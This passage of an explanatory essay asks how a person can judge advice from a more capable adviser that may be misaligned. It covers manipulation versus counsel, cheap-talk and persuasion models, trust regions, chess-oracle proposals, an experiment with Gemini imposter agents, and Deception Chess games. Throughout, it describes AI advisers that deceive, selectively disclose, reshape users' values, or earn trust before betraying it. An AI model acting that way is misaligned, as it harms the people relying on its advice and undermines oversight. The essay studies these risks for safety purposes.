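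Byrnes thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he used her. This treats a will as if it had no causes, but desires always have causes. The better an adviser can model someone, the more her deepest wishes look like predictable responses to circumstances. Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

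He finds that Vingean agency, the idea of an agent whose ends are easier to predict than its means, doesn't help. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could pursue them through a brilliant plan that nobody foresaw, and she would fit the description. Likewise, an onlooker can use the cellist's goals to make forecasts about her just as easily after the adviser has changed those goals as before.

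A more promising idea is an adviser that supplies information but has no preference about what its user ends up wanting. Byrnes says this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because an adviser cannot explain something new and difficult without caring whether the user understands. It has to plan how to change the user's beliefs, which partly determine what the user wants.

One reader replied that he could describe deception without mentioning free will. In his description, a speaker tells someone something false or incomplete, and she acts on it in a way that serves the speaker's preferences and not her own. This description covers lies and omissions, but not an adviser that tells the cellist only relevant truths and changes what she prefers.

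Byrnes is looking for a definition that he could build into a machine and that a superhuman optimiser couldn't get around. The cellist could manage with a less exact definition.

### Fixing the standard beforehand

In a footnote, Byrnes says that people should ideally judge an influence in advance, because a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about it in hindsight. The cellist could do this by writing down what she would count as success before she first talks to the adviser. If she writes that she wants to still be playing every week, and two years later says that playing no longer matters, she can tell from the note that her standard has changed, but not whether she has learned something or the adviser has worn her down.

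She could try to rule out any change to her values. Max Harms suggests, as a stopgap, that an AI system should avoid shifting a person's values from what they would be if the system did nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the rule concerns only what a person wants for its own sake. The system could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plans, but it could not tell her intense stories about suffering pigs to change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies. Harms admits that his rule would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

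Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* would allow a person's views to change, but only in ways that deserve her trust. He starts from van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which people should endorse their own future opinions. If the cellist learned that she would later be 80 percent sure that law suits her, she should be 80 percent sure now. The principle has exceptions, such as opinions she will form when drunk. Demski calls a change legitimate when the principle properly applies to it. He points out, in reply to Byrnes, that many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more.

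The cellist knows the adviser's goal, so she can already predict that she will be glad. On Demski's view, that is a reason to follow the advice only if she will become glad in a legitimate way. Working in a law office for a month might be a legitimate way to change her mind, but hearing two years of carefully timed remarks about musicians' pay would not. Demski warns that simply maximising endorsement would probably exploit some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. He expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. A reader objected that it is just as under-determined, since one person can hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy that lead to different results.

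Seth Herd, another of Byrnes's readers, thinks human judgement can settle enough cases. A user could tell an AI system not to do anything she would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases to her. This depends on the system following instructions. Another reader answered that if the system also had a goal of its own, it might arrange things so that she never asked awkward questions.

Under another proposal, which a reader attributes to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the adviser would act only if the people its user might become approved on the whole, including those she would become if it acted differently. The cellist who stayed in the orchestra would have a say alongside the one who became a lawyer. An irresistible advertisement would fail this test, because the selves who had never seen it could ask what it led to and reject it. But someone has to decide how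 much each self counts. If one experience would shift her values a full step towards law and nothing would shift them back, counting the selves with and without that experience equally would put their combined values half a step towards law, and different weights would give a different result.

One commenter would check whether the outcome depends on the person advised. If an adviser wants everyone to become a lawyer, cellists, nurses and farmers will all end up at law school, whatever they wanted at first. Good advice would lead them to different careers. Researchers could look for this pattern across many users, though they would have to allow for advice that is right for nearly everyone, such as to stop smoking.

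*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that a person's decisions can remain hers however capable her adviser is. Predicting what she will do is different from deciding it. If the adviser showed the cellist a proof that she would go to law school, she could still stay in the orchestra, and the proof would be wrong. Readers objected that the adviser could, without showing her any proof, start from the decision it wanted and work backwards to the words that would produce it, just as someone can boil a kettle without directing each molecule of water.

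The essay's author answered that such overpowering manipulation would mean the person was no longer present, so the decision would not be hers. This protects the claim, but the cellist would then need to know whether the contented law student is still her, which is as hard as knowing whether the adviser counselled her or changed her. Another reader asked about someone who mindlessly repeats whatever a cult leader says, and argued that he still chooses to obey and can reverse that choice. The cellist may likewise be able to refuse the adviser after two years, even if she no longer sees any reason to.

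## Formal models of advice from an interested adviser

The cellist's adviser could change what she wanted, but economists who study advice usually assume that the listener's preferences are fixed and that an adviser can change only her beliefs. In most of their models, the listener also knows the adviser's goal exactly, so the models are useful for measuring how much that knowledge protects her.

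### Cheap talk

Suppose a saver is deciding what share of her money to put into the stock market. The right share for her is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows it and she doesn't. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and the right share. The adviser would like her to invest 0.05 more than is right for her, perhaps because he earns commission, and his loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and that higher figure. She knows about this bias. Economists call his advice cheap talk because he can say anything without penalty and she can't check it.

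The adviser can't simply tell the decision-maker the right share, even though she knows how biased he is. If the right share is 0.40 and she believes whatever he says, he will say 0.45. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he will say 0.50, and if she then subtracts 0.10, he will say 0.55. Routine discounting failed in Liu and Sinchaisri's model for the same reason.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the possible equilibria, in which each side is already responding as well as it can to the other. They showed that in every equilibrium the adviser divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains the right share. With a bias of 0.05 there can be three intervals, which he might call "low", "middle" and "high". The saver then does best to invest the share at the middle of the reported interval.

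The cut points between intervals have to be in the right places, or the adviser will want to misreport. When the right share lies exactly on a cut point, he must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Let the lowest interval have width w and the next one width v. At the cut point between them the right share is w, so he would like the saver to invest w + 0.05. The two messages would lead her to invest w/2 or w + v/2. He is indifferent if the share he wants is halfway between these:

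w + 0.05 = ½(w/2 + w + v/2), which gives v = w + 0.2.

The same calculation applies at every cut point, so each interval is wider than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the bias. Three intervals of width w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 must add up to 1, so w is about 0.133. The cut points are therefore 0.133 and 0.467, and the saver invests 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A fourth interval will not fit, because the increases in width alone would add up to 1.2.

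In equilibrium, the adviser doesn't exaggerate because he can do so only in large steps. If the right share is 0.40, he wants her to invest 0.45. Saying "middle" leads her to invest 0.3, and saying "high" leads her to invest 0.733. Since 0.3 is closer to what he wants, he truthfully says "middle".

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models and lists the intervals for several other biases. The widths of these intervals determine the saver's average error.

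| Adviser's bias | Largest possible number of intervals | Saver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He reports the exact share | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With only one interval the adviser's words carry no information, and the saver invests 0.5 as she would have done without him.

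Because she knows the adviser's bias, he can't raise her average investment. Over many occasions she invests 0.5 on average, which is also the average of the right shares. But she loses detail, because "high" covers everything from 0.467 to 1, and she invests 0.733 whether the right share is 0.5 or 0.95. She knows that his bias makes the messages vague, but on a particular occasion she can't tell how far her choice is from the one she would have made with an unbiased adviser.

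The adviser loses too. His average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting the exact share and be believed. Both of them would be better off if he could not exaggerate.

The saver also needs to know what the adviser's words mean, which she can't work out from his goal alone. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, another part of the theorem is that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with a single cut point at 0.4, and another in which she ignores him altogether. She therefore can't tell from his bias alone whether "low" means below 0.133 or below 0.4. The model assumes that they already share an understanding of what his words mean.

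### Bayesian persuasion

An adviser who cannot lie may have more influence than one who can. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 percent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows his goal and how often his investigation would incriminate an innocent person.

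Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions by choosing an investigation that always incriminates guilty defendants and sometimes incriminates innocent ones.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. If the investigation incriminates a fraction q of the innocent, the judge sees 30 + 70q incriminating results, of which 30 are correct. She will convict if at least half are correct, so 70q can be as high as 30. The prosecutor therefore sets q at 3/7. The judge convicts 60 defendants, 30 of whom are innocent.

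Each conviction is rational because an incriminating result leaves a 50 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, so the judge expects to do as well by convicting as by acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two are equal, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If the investigation incriminated 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would still get 59 convictions.

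The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone without listening to the prosecutor.

This judge recognises her adviser's influence about as fully as anyone could. She knows the prosecutor's goal and method, and she knows that half the people she convicts would have gone free after a perfect investigation, although not which half. She still can't improve the outcome by ignoring him, because the 30 guilty defendants would then go free along with the 30 innocent ones.

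The judge could limit the prosecutor's influence if she could commit in advance to convicting only when the chance of guilt is at least 90 percent. To win convictions, he would then have to choose an investigation that incriminates no more than about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants. She would convict about 33 people and reach the right verdict for about 97 of the 100 defendants. But this works only if he believes her commitment. If he brought her a result that showed a 60 percent chance of guilt, she would do better by convicting, and if he expects her to give in, he has no reason to run the more accurate investigation. A legal standard of proof can hold a judge to her commitment, but most people who take advice have nothing similar.

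Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the problem to an AI adviser and a series of yes-or-no questions. The person wants to answer as many as possible correctly, while the AI system wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. Someone who guesses from what she already knows can expect to get at least half right, so perfect information could at most double her score. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the system communicates in the way that best serves its own goal, it can raise her expected score by at most half. If the answers are statistically independent, it can't raise her score at all, as with the judge. If they are related, she can gain something, and in an example with six questions her score rises by about 26 percent.

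The prosecutor succeeds because he has to report whatever the investigation finds. If he could just say that a defendant was guilty, he would say it about everyone, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. The legal duty to be honest therefore helps him but not the judge. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that advice from today's language models is closer to cheap talk, because the models usually see the relevant information before they answer and can't commit to a way of answering that outsiders could verify.

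A prosecutor might also run the investigation he promised, then secretly order more tests and report only the results that help his case. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse this kind of adviser in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. They prove that if hiding results would help him and the listener is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests he can run, he can't do as well as an adviser who is bound to report every result. In this model, the listener's uncertainty about the adviser's abilities hurts him, provided she is aware of it and draws the right conclusions from it.

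In the saver's case, a smaller bias allows more intervals, so the adviser can tell her more. But Kamenica and Gentzkow found that in their model, aligning the two sides' interests more closely can reduce how much the adviser reveals.

### Evidence that can be checked

Some advisers can prove what they say but are free to leave things out. A listener who knows what such an adviser wants may be able to learn everything he knows. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) analysed this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) restate the result for a seller and a buyer in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*. The seller knows the quality of his goods and always wants to sell more. The buyer wants to buy more if the quality is higher. The seller can prove that the quality lies within a certain range, but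 the range must include the true quality.

Suppose there are five grades, with grade 5 the best. A seller with grade 5 goods will prove it, because he would sell less by saying anything else. So if a seller proves only that his goods are grade 3 or better, the buyer can rule out grade 5. She can then rule out grade 4, because a seller with grade 4 goods would have wanted to distinguish himself from one with grade 3. In general, she should assume the lowest grade consistent with the evidence, which here is grade 3. The seller therefore can't gain by being vague, and the buyer learns the true grade.

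The buyer can do this even if she is far less expert than the seller and can't judge the goods herself, as long as she knows which way he wants to push her and what he could have proved. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated listener who is well informed about the relevant facts and the advisers' preferences may not need several advisers to compete for her attention, but that even competition is not generally enough for a listener who lacks those advantages.

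The buyer's rule fails if she doesn't know what the seller could have proved. In Heifetz and colleagues' example, goods vary in two ways but the buyer has thought of only one. If the goods are wine, for instance, she knows that wine can be good or poor, but it has never occurred to her that bottles differ in age. Ageing improves good wine and spoils poor wine, so the best bottles are good and old, and the worst are poor and old. She assumes that any wine is young unless someone mentions its age.

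A merchant with good old wine will tell a buyer about its age, and she will buy more. A merchant with poor old wine will keep quiet about age. The buyer knows to be sceptical about quality, so she will work out that his wine is poor. But she will buy as much as if it were young, because she doesn't notice that he has left anything out about age.

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this with people playing buyers and sellers. In one version the buyers knew about both features of the goods, and in the other they had no conception of the second. As the theory predicts, information came out fully only in the first version. But the result came from sellers who confused buyers by naively mentioning the second feature, not from the mechanism in the theory. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sellers strategically keep quiet about things buyers haven't thought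 of.

An adviser far more capable than its listener will often know of considerations she has never imagined, much as the air conditioner in Yudkowsky's example would have been beyond the understanding of anyone in the eleventh century. If she assumed the worst about everything she might have failed to think of, she would reject even an honest adviser's advice, because the adviser could never prove enough to satisfy her.

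### When the listener cannot work out the strategy

The saver, the judge and the buyer all know more than just the adviser's goal. The saver knows which shares "high" stands for, the judge knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, and the buyer knows what the seller could have proved. Each can work out the adviser's strategy, which is his rule for turning what he knows into what he says. Someone advised by a far more capable system usually can't, just as the weak chess player who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can't predict its next move.

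She might learn the strategy from experience, without calculating anything. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019), in *Strategic Interpretations*, explain that economists usually imagine a listener who has a large record of past messages and of what turned out to be true. A saver with such a record could look up what the right share had been each time the adviser said "high". But the record is useful only if the adviser keeps using words the same way. And someone who asks whether to change career has no record of her own earlier career changes.

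Eliaz and colleagues study a listener who has neither the record nor the ability to work out the adviser's strategy. She understands only the parts of a message that the adviser explains to her. The explanations are accurate, but the adviser chooses which parts to explain. Their model can be applied to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor and judge.

Suppose the prosecutor presents fingerprints, fibres and phone records. If the defendant is guilty, all three are incriminating. If he is innocent, only one is, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. The judge can't interpret the evidence herself. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor has an expert explain only the incriminating item. When the defendant is guilty, the expert explains one item chosen at random.

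Suppose the expert truthfully tells the judge that fibres like these turn up in every case with a guilty defendant and in a third of the cases with an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and about 23 innocent people would have such fibres in their cases, so she puts the chance of guilt at 56 percent and convicts. She would have reasoned the same way about the fingerprints or the phone records, so she convicts everybody.

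| Items of evidence | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

With one item, there is nothing to leave unexplained, and the result is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's. With three, the judge does far worse than if she had never listened. A judge who understood the strategy could always do at least as well, on average, as without the evidence.

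This judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, so it is a strong assumption that she draws no conclusions from his choice of what to explain. A more suspicious judge would ask about the other two items. If he wouldn't explain them, she could assume they favoured the defendant and acquit. She would then acquit everyone and be right 70 times in 100. Knowing his goal would have kept her from being worse off for listening, but she would have learned none of the information in his evidence.

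### Trust regions

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how a person should use advice if she can't work out the adviser's strategy and doesn't know its goal. In their model, the adviser is aligned with a known probability, written α, and then truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything at all. The listener judges each possible rule for responding to advice by

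α × (her average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (the lowest average payoff that any misaligned behaviour could cause),

and picks the rule with the highest total. She need not believe that a misaligned adviser is trying to hurt her. She prepares for the worst because she can't rule out anything that it might say.

Suppose a homebuyer wants to know whether a house is structurally sound. She thinks sound and unsound are equally likely. Her adviser knows the answer and has an 80 percent chance of being aligned. She must choose a probability that the house is sound, and her loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the house is sound and 0 if it isn't.

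If she ignores the adviser, her probability stays at 0.5 and she always loses 0.25. If she believes everything it says, she loses nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. A misaligned adviser could be wrong every time, so her average loss could be as high as 0.20.

She can do better by setting her probability to 0.8 when the adviser says "sound" and to 0.2 when it says "unsound". She then loses 0.04 when the adviser is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. Her average loss is at most 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which occurs if a misaligned adviser always lies. No rule can guarantee her a smaller average loss, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct probabilities against an adviser that lies whenever it is misaligned.

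Dworczak and Smolin prove that the listener's best rule is always to set a trust region, a range of reports that she takes at face value, and to treat any report outside it as if it lay on the edge. In the house buyer's case, the region runs from 20 to 80 percent. When the edge has several points, she uses the one that would leave her best off if the original report were true.

A wider trust region lets her learn more from an aligned adviser, but it also lets a misaligned one move her further. The house buyer's adviser is always certain, so all its reports fall outside her region. Most advisers are sometimes unsure, and she can then trust their moderate reports but not their extreme ones. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor has her own opinion about whether a patient is ill and also receives a probability from an AI system that has read the patient's scan. If mistakes in either direction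 are equally bad and the system is 75 percent likely to be aligned, she should trust its reports between about 36 and 64 percent. If it reports 95 percent, she should treat this as 64 percent and combine it with her own opinion.

The region grows slowly as the system becomes more trustworthy. At 99 percent alignment it runs from about 8 to 92 percent, so the doctor should still not fully believe a report of near certainty. Truthful reports that extreme are rare, and a misaligned system has the most to gain from sending them. In equilibrium, a misaligned system sends only reports outside the region, so she can fully believe any report inside it. The region also depends on the stakes. If failing to test a sick patient is the worse mistake, the region moves up, and she trusts high probabilities more and low ones less.

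### How likely alignment has to be

With two possible states, such as a house being sound or unsound, advice has no guaranteed value unless the adviser is more likely than not to be aligned. If the chance of alignment is exactly one half and a misaligned adviser always lies, the buyer is as likely to hear "sound" about an unsound house as about a sound one, and so learns nothing from the advice. If the chance is lower, a misaligned adviser can make the advice equally uninformative by lying only some of the time.

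The threshold can be much lower when there are many possible states. Suppose a boiler has one of ten equally likely faults, and an adviser that knows which one has only a 20 percent chance of being aligned. A misaligned adviser that wants its answers to be useless has to spread its lies over the nine wrong faults. Taking both kinds of adviser together, the owner hears each wrong fault about 9 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent of the time. The fault she hears is therefore right 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a guess. The advice becomes worthless only when the chance of alignment falls to 10 percent, because then every fault can be named equally often. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states the threshold is at least 1/N and at most one half. Its exact value depends on what the adviser knows.

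Someone whose adviser is probably misaligned can benefit from this only if she can respond to small changes in probability. The boiler's owner can do so if she is deciding which part to check first. But if she has only two options and no information of her own, the threshold is at least one half regardless of the number of states, and her best rule is almost always to trust the adviser completely or not at all.

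Suppose the house buyer only has to decide whether to buy each house. Out of 100 similar houses, buying all the good ones would earn her £3 million and buying all the bad ones would lose her £1 million. If she ignored the adviser, she would buy every house and earn £2 million. If she followed its advice, she would earn £3 million with an aligned adviser and lose £1 million with one that always lied. With an 80 percent chance that the adviser is aligned, following its advice would earn her £2.2 million on average, so she should follow it. At 75 percent, she would earn £2 million on average either way, and below that she should ignore the advice.

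*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies the related question of how far to delegate decisions about different groups of people to an AI system that may be misaligned, and its answer is more gradual. As the person in charge gives more weight to the worst case, she moves from full trust to full distrust one group at a time, starting with the groups where hedging gives the best return.

A trust region lets the house buyer limit her adviser's influence without ever finding out whether it is aligned or whether a particular answer was a lie. But she still needs to know some things that would be hard to learn about a far more capable adviser. She needs the probability that it is aligned, which the model gives her no way to estimate, and she needs to know how good an aligned adviser's information would be. She also needs a complete list of the possible states, so the wine buyer's difficulty remains. If the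 house's real problem is one she has never heard of, she can't have assigned it a probability.

### The value of knowing the direction

Now suppose the house buyer learns that a misaligned adviser would want her to buy the house. Such an adviser would therefore say "sound" every time. Everything else stays the same, including the 80 percent chance that her adviser is aligned.

Of 100 houses, 50 are sound, and the adviser calls all of them sound. Of the 50 unsound houses, an aligned adviser correctly reports 40 and a misaligned one calls the other 10 sound. The buyer can be certain that a report of "unsound" is true, because only an aligned adviser would make it. She hears "sound" 60 times, and the house is sound in 50 of those cases, or 83 percent. Her average loss is zero after "unsound" and 5/6 × 1/6, or about 0.139, after "sound". Her overall average loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.139, or about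 0.083.

| How she treats the advice | Probability after "sound" | Probability after "unsound" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Believes all of it | 1 | 0 | up to 0.20 |
| Guards against any misaligned behaviour | 0.8 | 0.2 | up to 0.16 |
| Knows that a misaligned adviser always says "sound" | 0.83 | 0 | 0.083 |

Knowing the direction of the adviser's goal roughly halves the loss she has to prepare for, from 0.16 to 0.083. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* deals with a closely related case, in which a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether it is the official report or one the country's leader has chosen.

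Most of the improvement is in her worst-case loss. If a misaligned adviser always says "sound", her average loss under the cautious rule of 0.8 and 0.2 is only 0.10, because the adviser tells the truth about every sound house. Knowing its goal would then reduce her actual loss by less than 0.02. The rest of the improvement comes from no longer having to prepare for an adviser that lies about every house.

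Relying on what she has learned is also risky. If she is wrong about the goal, and a misaligned adviser lies about both sound and unsound houses, her probabilities of 0.83 and 0 will give her a loss of about 0.18, more than the 0.16 that the cautious rule would have guaranteed. The risk comes from treating "unsound" as certainly true, which is safe only if a misaligned adviser would never say it.

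Knowing the goal is this useful because the adviser can say only two things, and only one of them helps to sell the house. The buyer can therefore deduce exactly what a misaligned adviser will say, so knowing its goal amounts to knowing its strategy. The same is true of a chess opponent who could only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a player should resign.

Suppose the buyer also asks whether the roof or the drains need attention first. She thinks the two are equally likely, an aligned adviser will tell her the truth, and her loss is still the square of her error. Of the four possible answers, "sound, roof first" and "sound, drains first" serve a misaligned adviser's goal equally well. She can still predict that it will say "sound", but not which repair it will put first, so on that question she has to guard against either answer.

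When the adviser says "unsound", she knows it is aligned and can also believe what it says about the repairs. When it says "sound", the chance it is aligned falls from 80 percent to 67 percent, because 40 of the 60 "sound" answers come from aligned advisers and 20 from misaligned ones. If a misaligned adviser might always name the wrong repair, the best she can do after "sound" is to give the repair the adviser names a probability of two thirds. Her average loss on this question is 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.133.

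| Question | Guaranteed loss without knowing the goal | Guaranteed loss knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the house sound? | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| Roof or drains first? | 0.16 | 0.133 |

Knowing the goal still helps her a little with the repairs, but only because an adviser who says "unsound" must be aligned. To do much better, she would need to know the adviser's method. Her loss on the repairs would fall to 0.075 if she knew that a misaligned adviser always named the drains, for instance because they sound cheaper to fix, and to zero if she knew that it told the truth about everything except whether the house was sound.

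A real survey might run to forty pages and cover the wiring, the damp, the neighbours' extension and what each repair would cost. If the buyer knows that the adviser may want a sale, she can discount its verdict that the house is sound. But many different surveys would support that verdict, and an adviser who understood houses far better than she does could choose among them for reasons she would never guess. She would need the survey to decide how much to offer, but she would not know which pages to doubt.

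## Chess games with dishonest advisers

The house buyer may never find out whether the roof really needed attention before the drains, or how much better than her the adviser understood houses. In chess, advice can be checked and ratings measure the gap in ability. A dishonest chess adviser also has an exact goal, which is for the player to lose. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, explains that only differences between ratings matter, and that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 percent, rising to over 99 percent at 1,000 points. Chess programs, or engines, had reached ratings of about 3200 by 2015, when the world champion Magnus Carlsen was rated 2850. An engine can therefore review a game afterwards and judge every piece of advice more reliably than the people who gave or received it. It scores positions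 in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so advice that worsens the player's position by 300 centipawns does about as much harm as giving away three pawns.

Ratings measure how well an adviser plays but not how well he persuades, and a dishonest adviser needs both skills.

### Chess oracles

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training chess engines, called oracles, that advise a player instead of playing. Each player gets one oracle, whose goal is either for her to win or for her to lose. She knows how likely each kind is but not which one she has. Both kinds are far better at chess than she and her opponent are, and hostile oracles are common enough that she would do better to ignore all advice than to follow all of it.

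Training would take millions of games, so at first another program would play the part of the advised player. It could choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. This would record what the player would have done without the advice, a comparison that the savings adviser's user lacked. The most important result would be the minimum chance of being friendly that an oracle needs before the player listens to it. Miller and colleagues would consider a minimum of 40 percent worse news for people dealing with powerful AI than a minimum of 20 percent.

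Good advice early in a game might show that an oracle is friendly. Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to explain when it does, illustrated here with invented values. One door hides a prize worth 10, another hides a prize worth 3, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. If the first suggestion leads her to the 10, she can trust the second, because a hostile oracle would not let her win 10 just to keep her from winning 3. But suppose another door hides a trap that takes 100 from her if she opens it second. A hostile oracle would then lead her to the 10 first, so finding it is no longer evidence of whether the oracle is friendly.

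A hostile chess oracle that gives good advice gains the player's trust but also improves her position, perhaps so much that she can win without further help. To do harm, it has to find moves that look good to her but turn out badly a few moves later. A friendly oracle also has to consider how moves look, because the best move is sometimes so strange that the player would reject it.

Nobody appears to have built these oracles. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes related engines, which share their side's moves with Maia, a program that imitates weaker human players. A version that only set traps for the opposing team's Maia scored 62.5 percent against a team with an ordinary strong engine. A version that only tried to help its own Maia scored 57 percent. The researchers suspect that tricking a weak player is easier than helping one. But these engines made their own moves and never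 had to persuade anyone.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) comes closer. Four copies of Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro play as a team against the engine Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200. On each turn, the team discusses four candidate moves and votes. In some games, one copy is an imposter that argues for a weak move. The researchers refined the imposter's methods over many rounds, and in some games they warned the team that it might contain an imposter. The table gives the team's median final position in centipawns, over 20 games in each case.

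| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Early imposter | −116 | +72 |
| Refined imposter | −284.5 | +145 |

The warned teams knew that someone might have a hostile goal, but not who. The warning improved their result by more than four pawns against the refined imposter. When everyone was honest, it worsened the result by about one and a half pawns, as the agents accused one another and sometimes themselves. The warned teams did well even though the model was poor at recognising imposters, missing 61 percent of them when the researchers gave it complete discussions to judge. The team did best against the refined imposter, at +262, when a separate program trained on labelled discussions silently expelled any agent it rated as probably the imposter.

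However, this experiment had no capability gap. The imposter was a copy of the model it was meant to mislead, and it had no sure way to identify bad moves.

### Two games in 2023

In 2023, a small group of volunteers took the role of the advisers. Zane, who organised the first game, describes it in *Deception Chess* (2023). Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US scale, played the engine Komodo 12, whose true strength Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Alex had three advisers rated up to about 1500 or 1600. Zane was honest, while Aphyer and Adam wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that he was being deceived, but not by whom. They discussed the moves in a group chat and used about two and a half of their three hours.

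Alex's first big mistake came on move 17, when he pushed a pawn on Adam's suggestion. Zane had not noticed the engine's best reply, so he raised little objection. On move 21, Zane wanted Alex to move his queen to an advanced central square. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, so he argued against it, saying that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help the engine. Alex believed him and chose a more cautious square. Aphyer had invented the danger, but analysis after the game showed that the queen could have been trapped, so he had accidentally saved Alex from a move that might have lost the game.

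On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice. Alex played something else and still won easily. Afterwards he gave a 70 percent chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex concentrated on judging moves instead of finding out who was lying. He only played moves that at least one adviser had recommended, took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself, and he could tell he was playing better than usual.

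Alex was also lucky. Aphyer had planned to give honest advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, which is the danger Miller and colleagues had foreseen with a hostile oracle that starts by giving good advice. But the engine played so badly that the game ended before Aphyer could carry out his plan. Aphyer thought he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the engine had lasted another 15 moves.

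The second game had a wider skill gap. Max, who was new to chess, played Komodo 10, which is rated 1400 on Chess.com, though that figure is somewhat inflated. His advisers, Conor, Blake and Henri, were all rated about 1900 on the same site, and only Conor was honest. They again had three hours and used a little over two. Max was unsure of chess notation, which caused at least one wrong move.

On move 22, Max's knight could capture a rook, but his queen was under attack. Blake told him to take the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time, so he took the rook immediately. The engine took his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later. After the game, Max said he had been sure Blake was lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly named Henri with 90 percent confidence.

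So Alex successfully resisted his advisers' influence while trusting the wrong person, and Max followed an adviser whom he said he had recognised as a liar. But Max reported his suspicion only after the game, and he may have become sure only when he lost his queen. Even if he was already sure on move 22, he still had to work out under pressure whether this suggestion was bad, since a liar will sometimes recommend good moves. Conor had told him it was bad, but this was hard to show because the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner and mostly had to argue from general principles.

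Two games can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. The advisers were also far from superhuman. Alex's strongest advisers were rated about 700 points above him, while a top engine would be rated more than 2,000 points above him. The liars did not know who else was lying, so they could not coordinate. Both players could also compare advice from three people, which someone with a single adviser can't do.

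Readers disagreed about whether the confusion over notation spoiled the second game as a test. Some thought it did, because a beginner who misreads the moves would lose even with three honest advisers. Others replied that anyone who relies on a far more capable adviser will be confused about basic things, and that a good adviser has to prevent the resulting mistakes. Zane organised only two games.

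### Debates about a single position

Soon after the first game, Richard Willis published two chess positions for readers to try. In each, two imaginary AI advisers recommended different moves, and only one was truthful. Willis wrote both advisers' arguments himself, whereas in controlled debate experiments separate debaters take the two sides.

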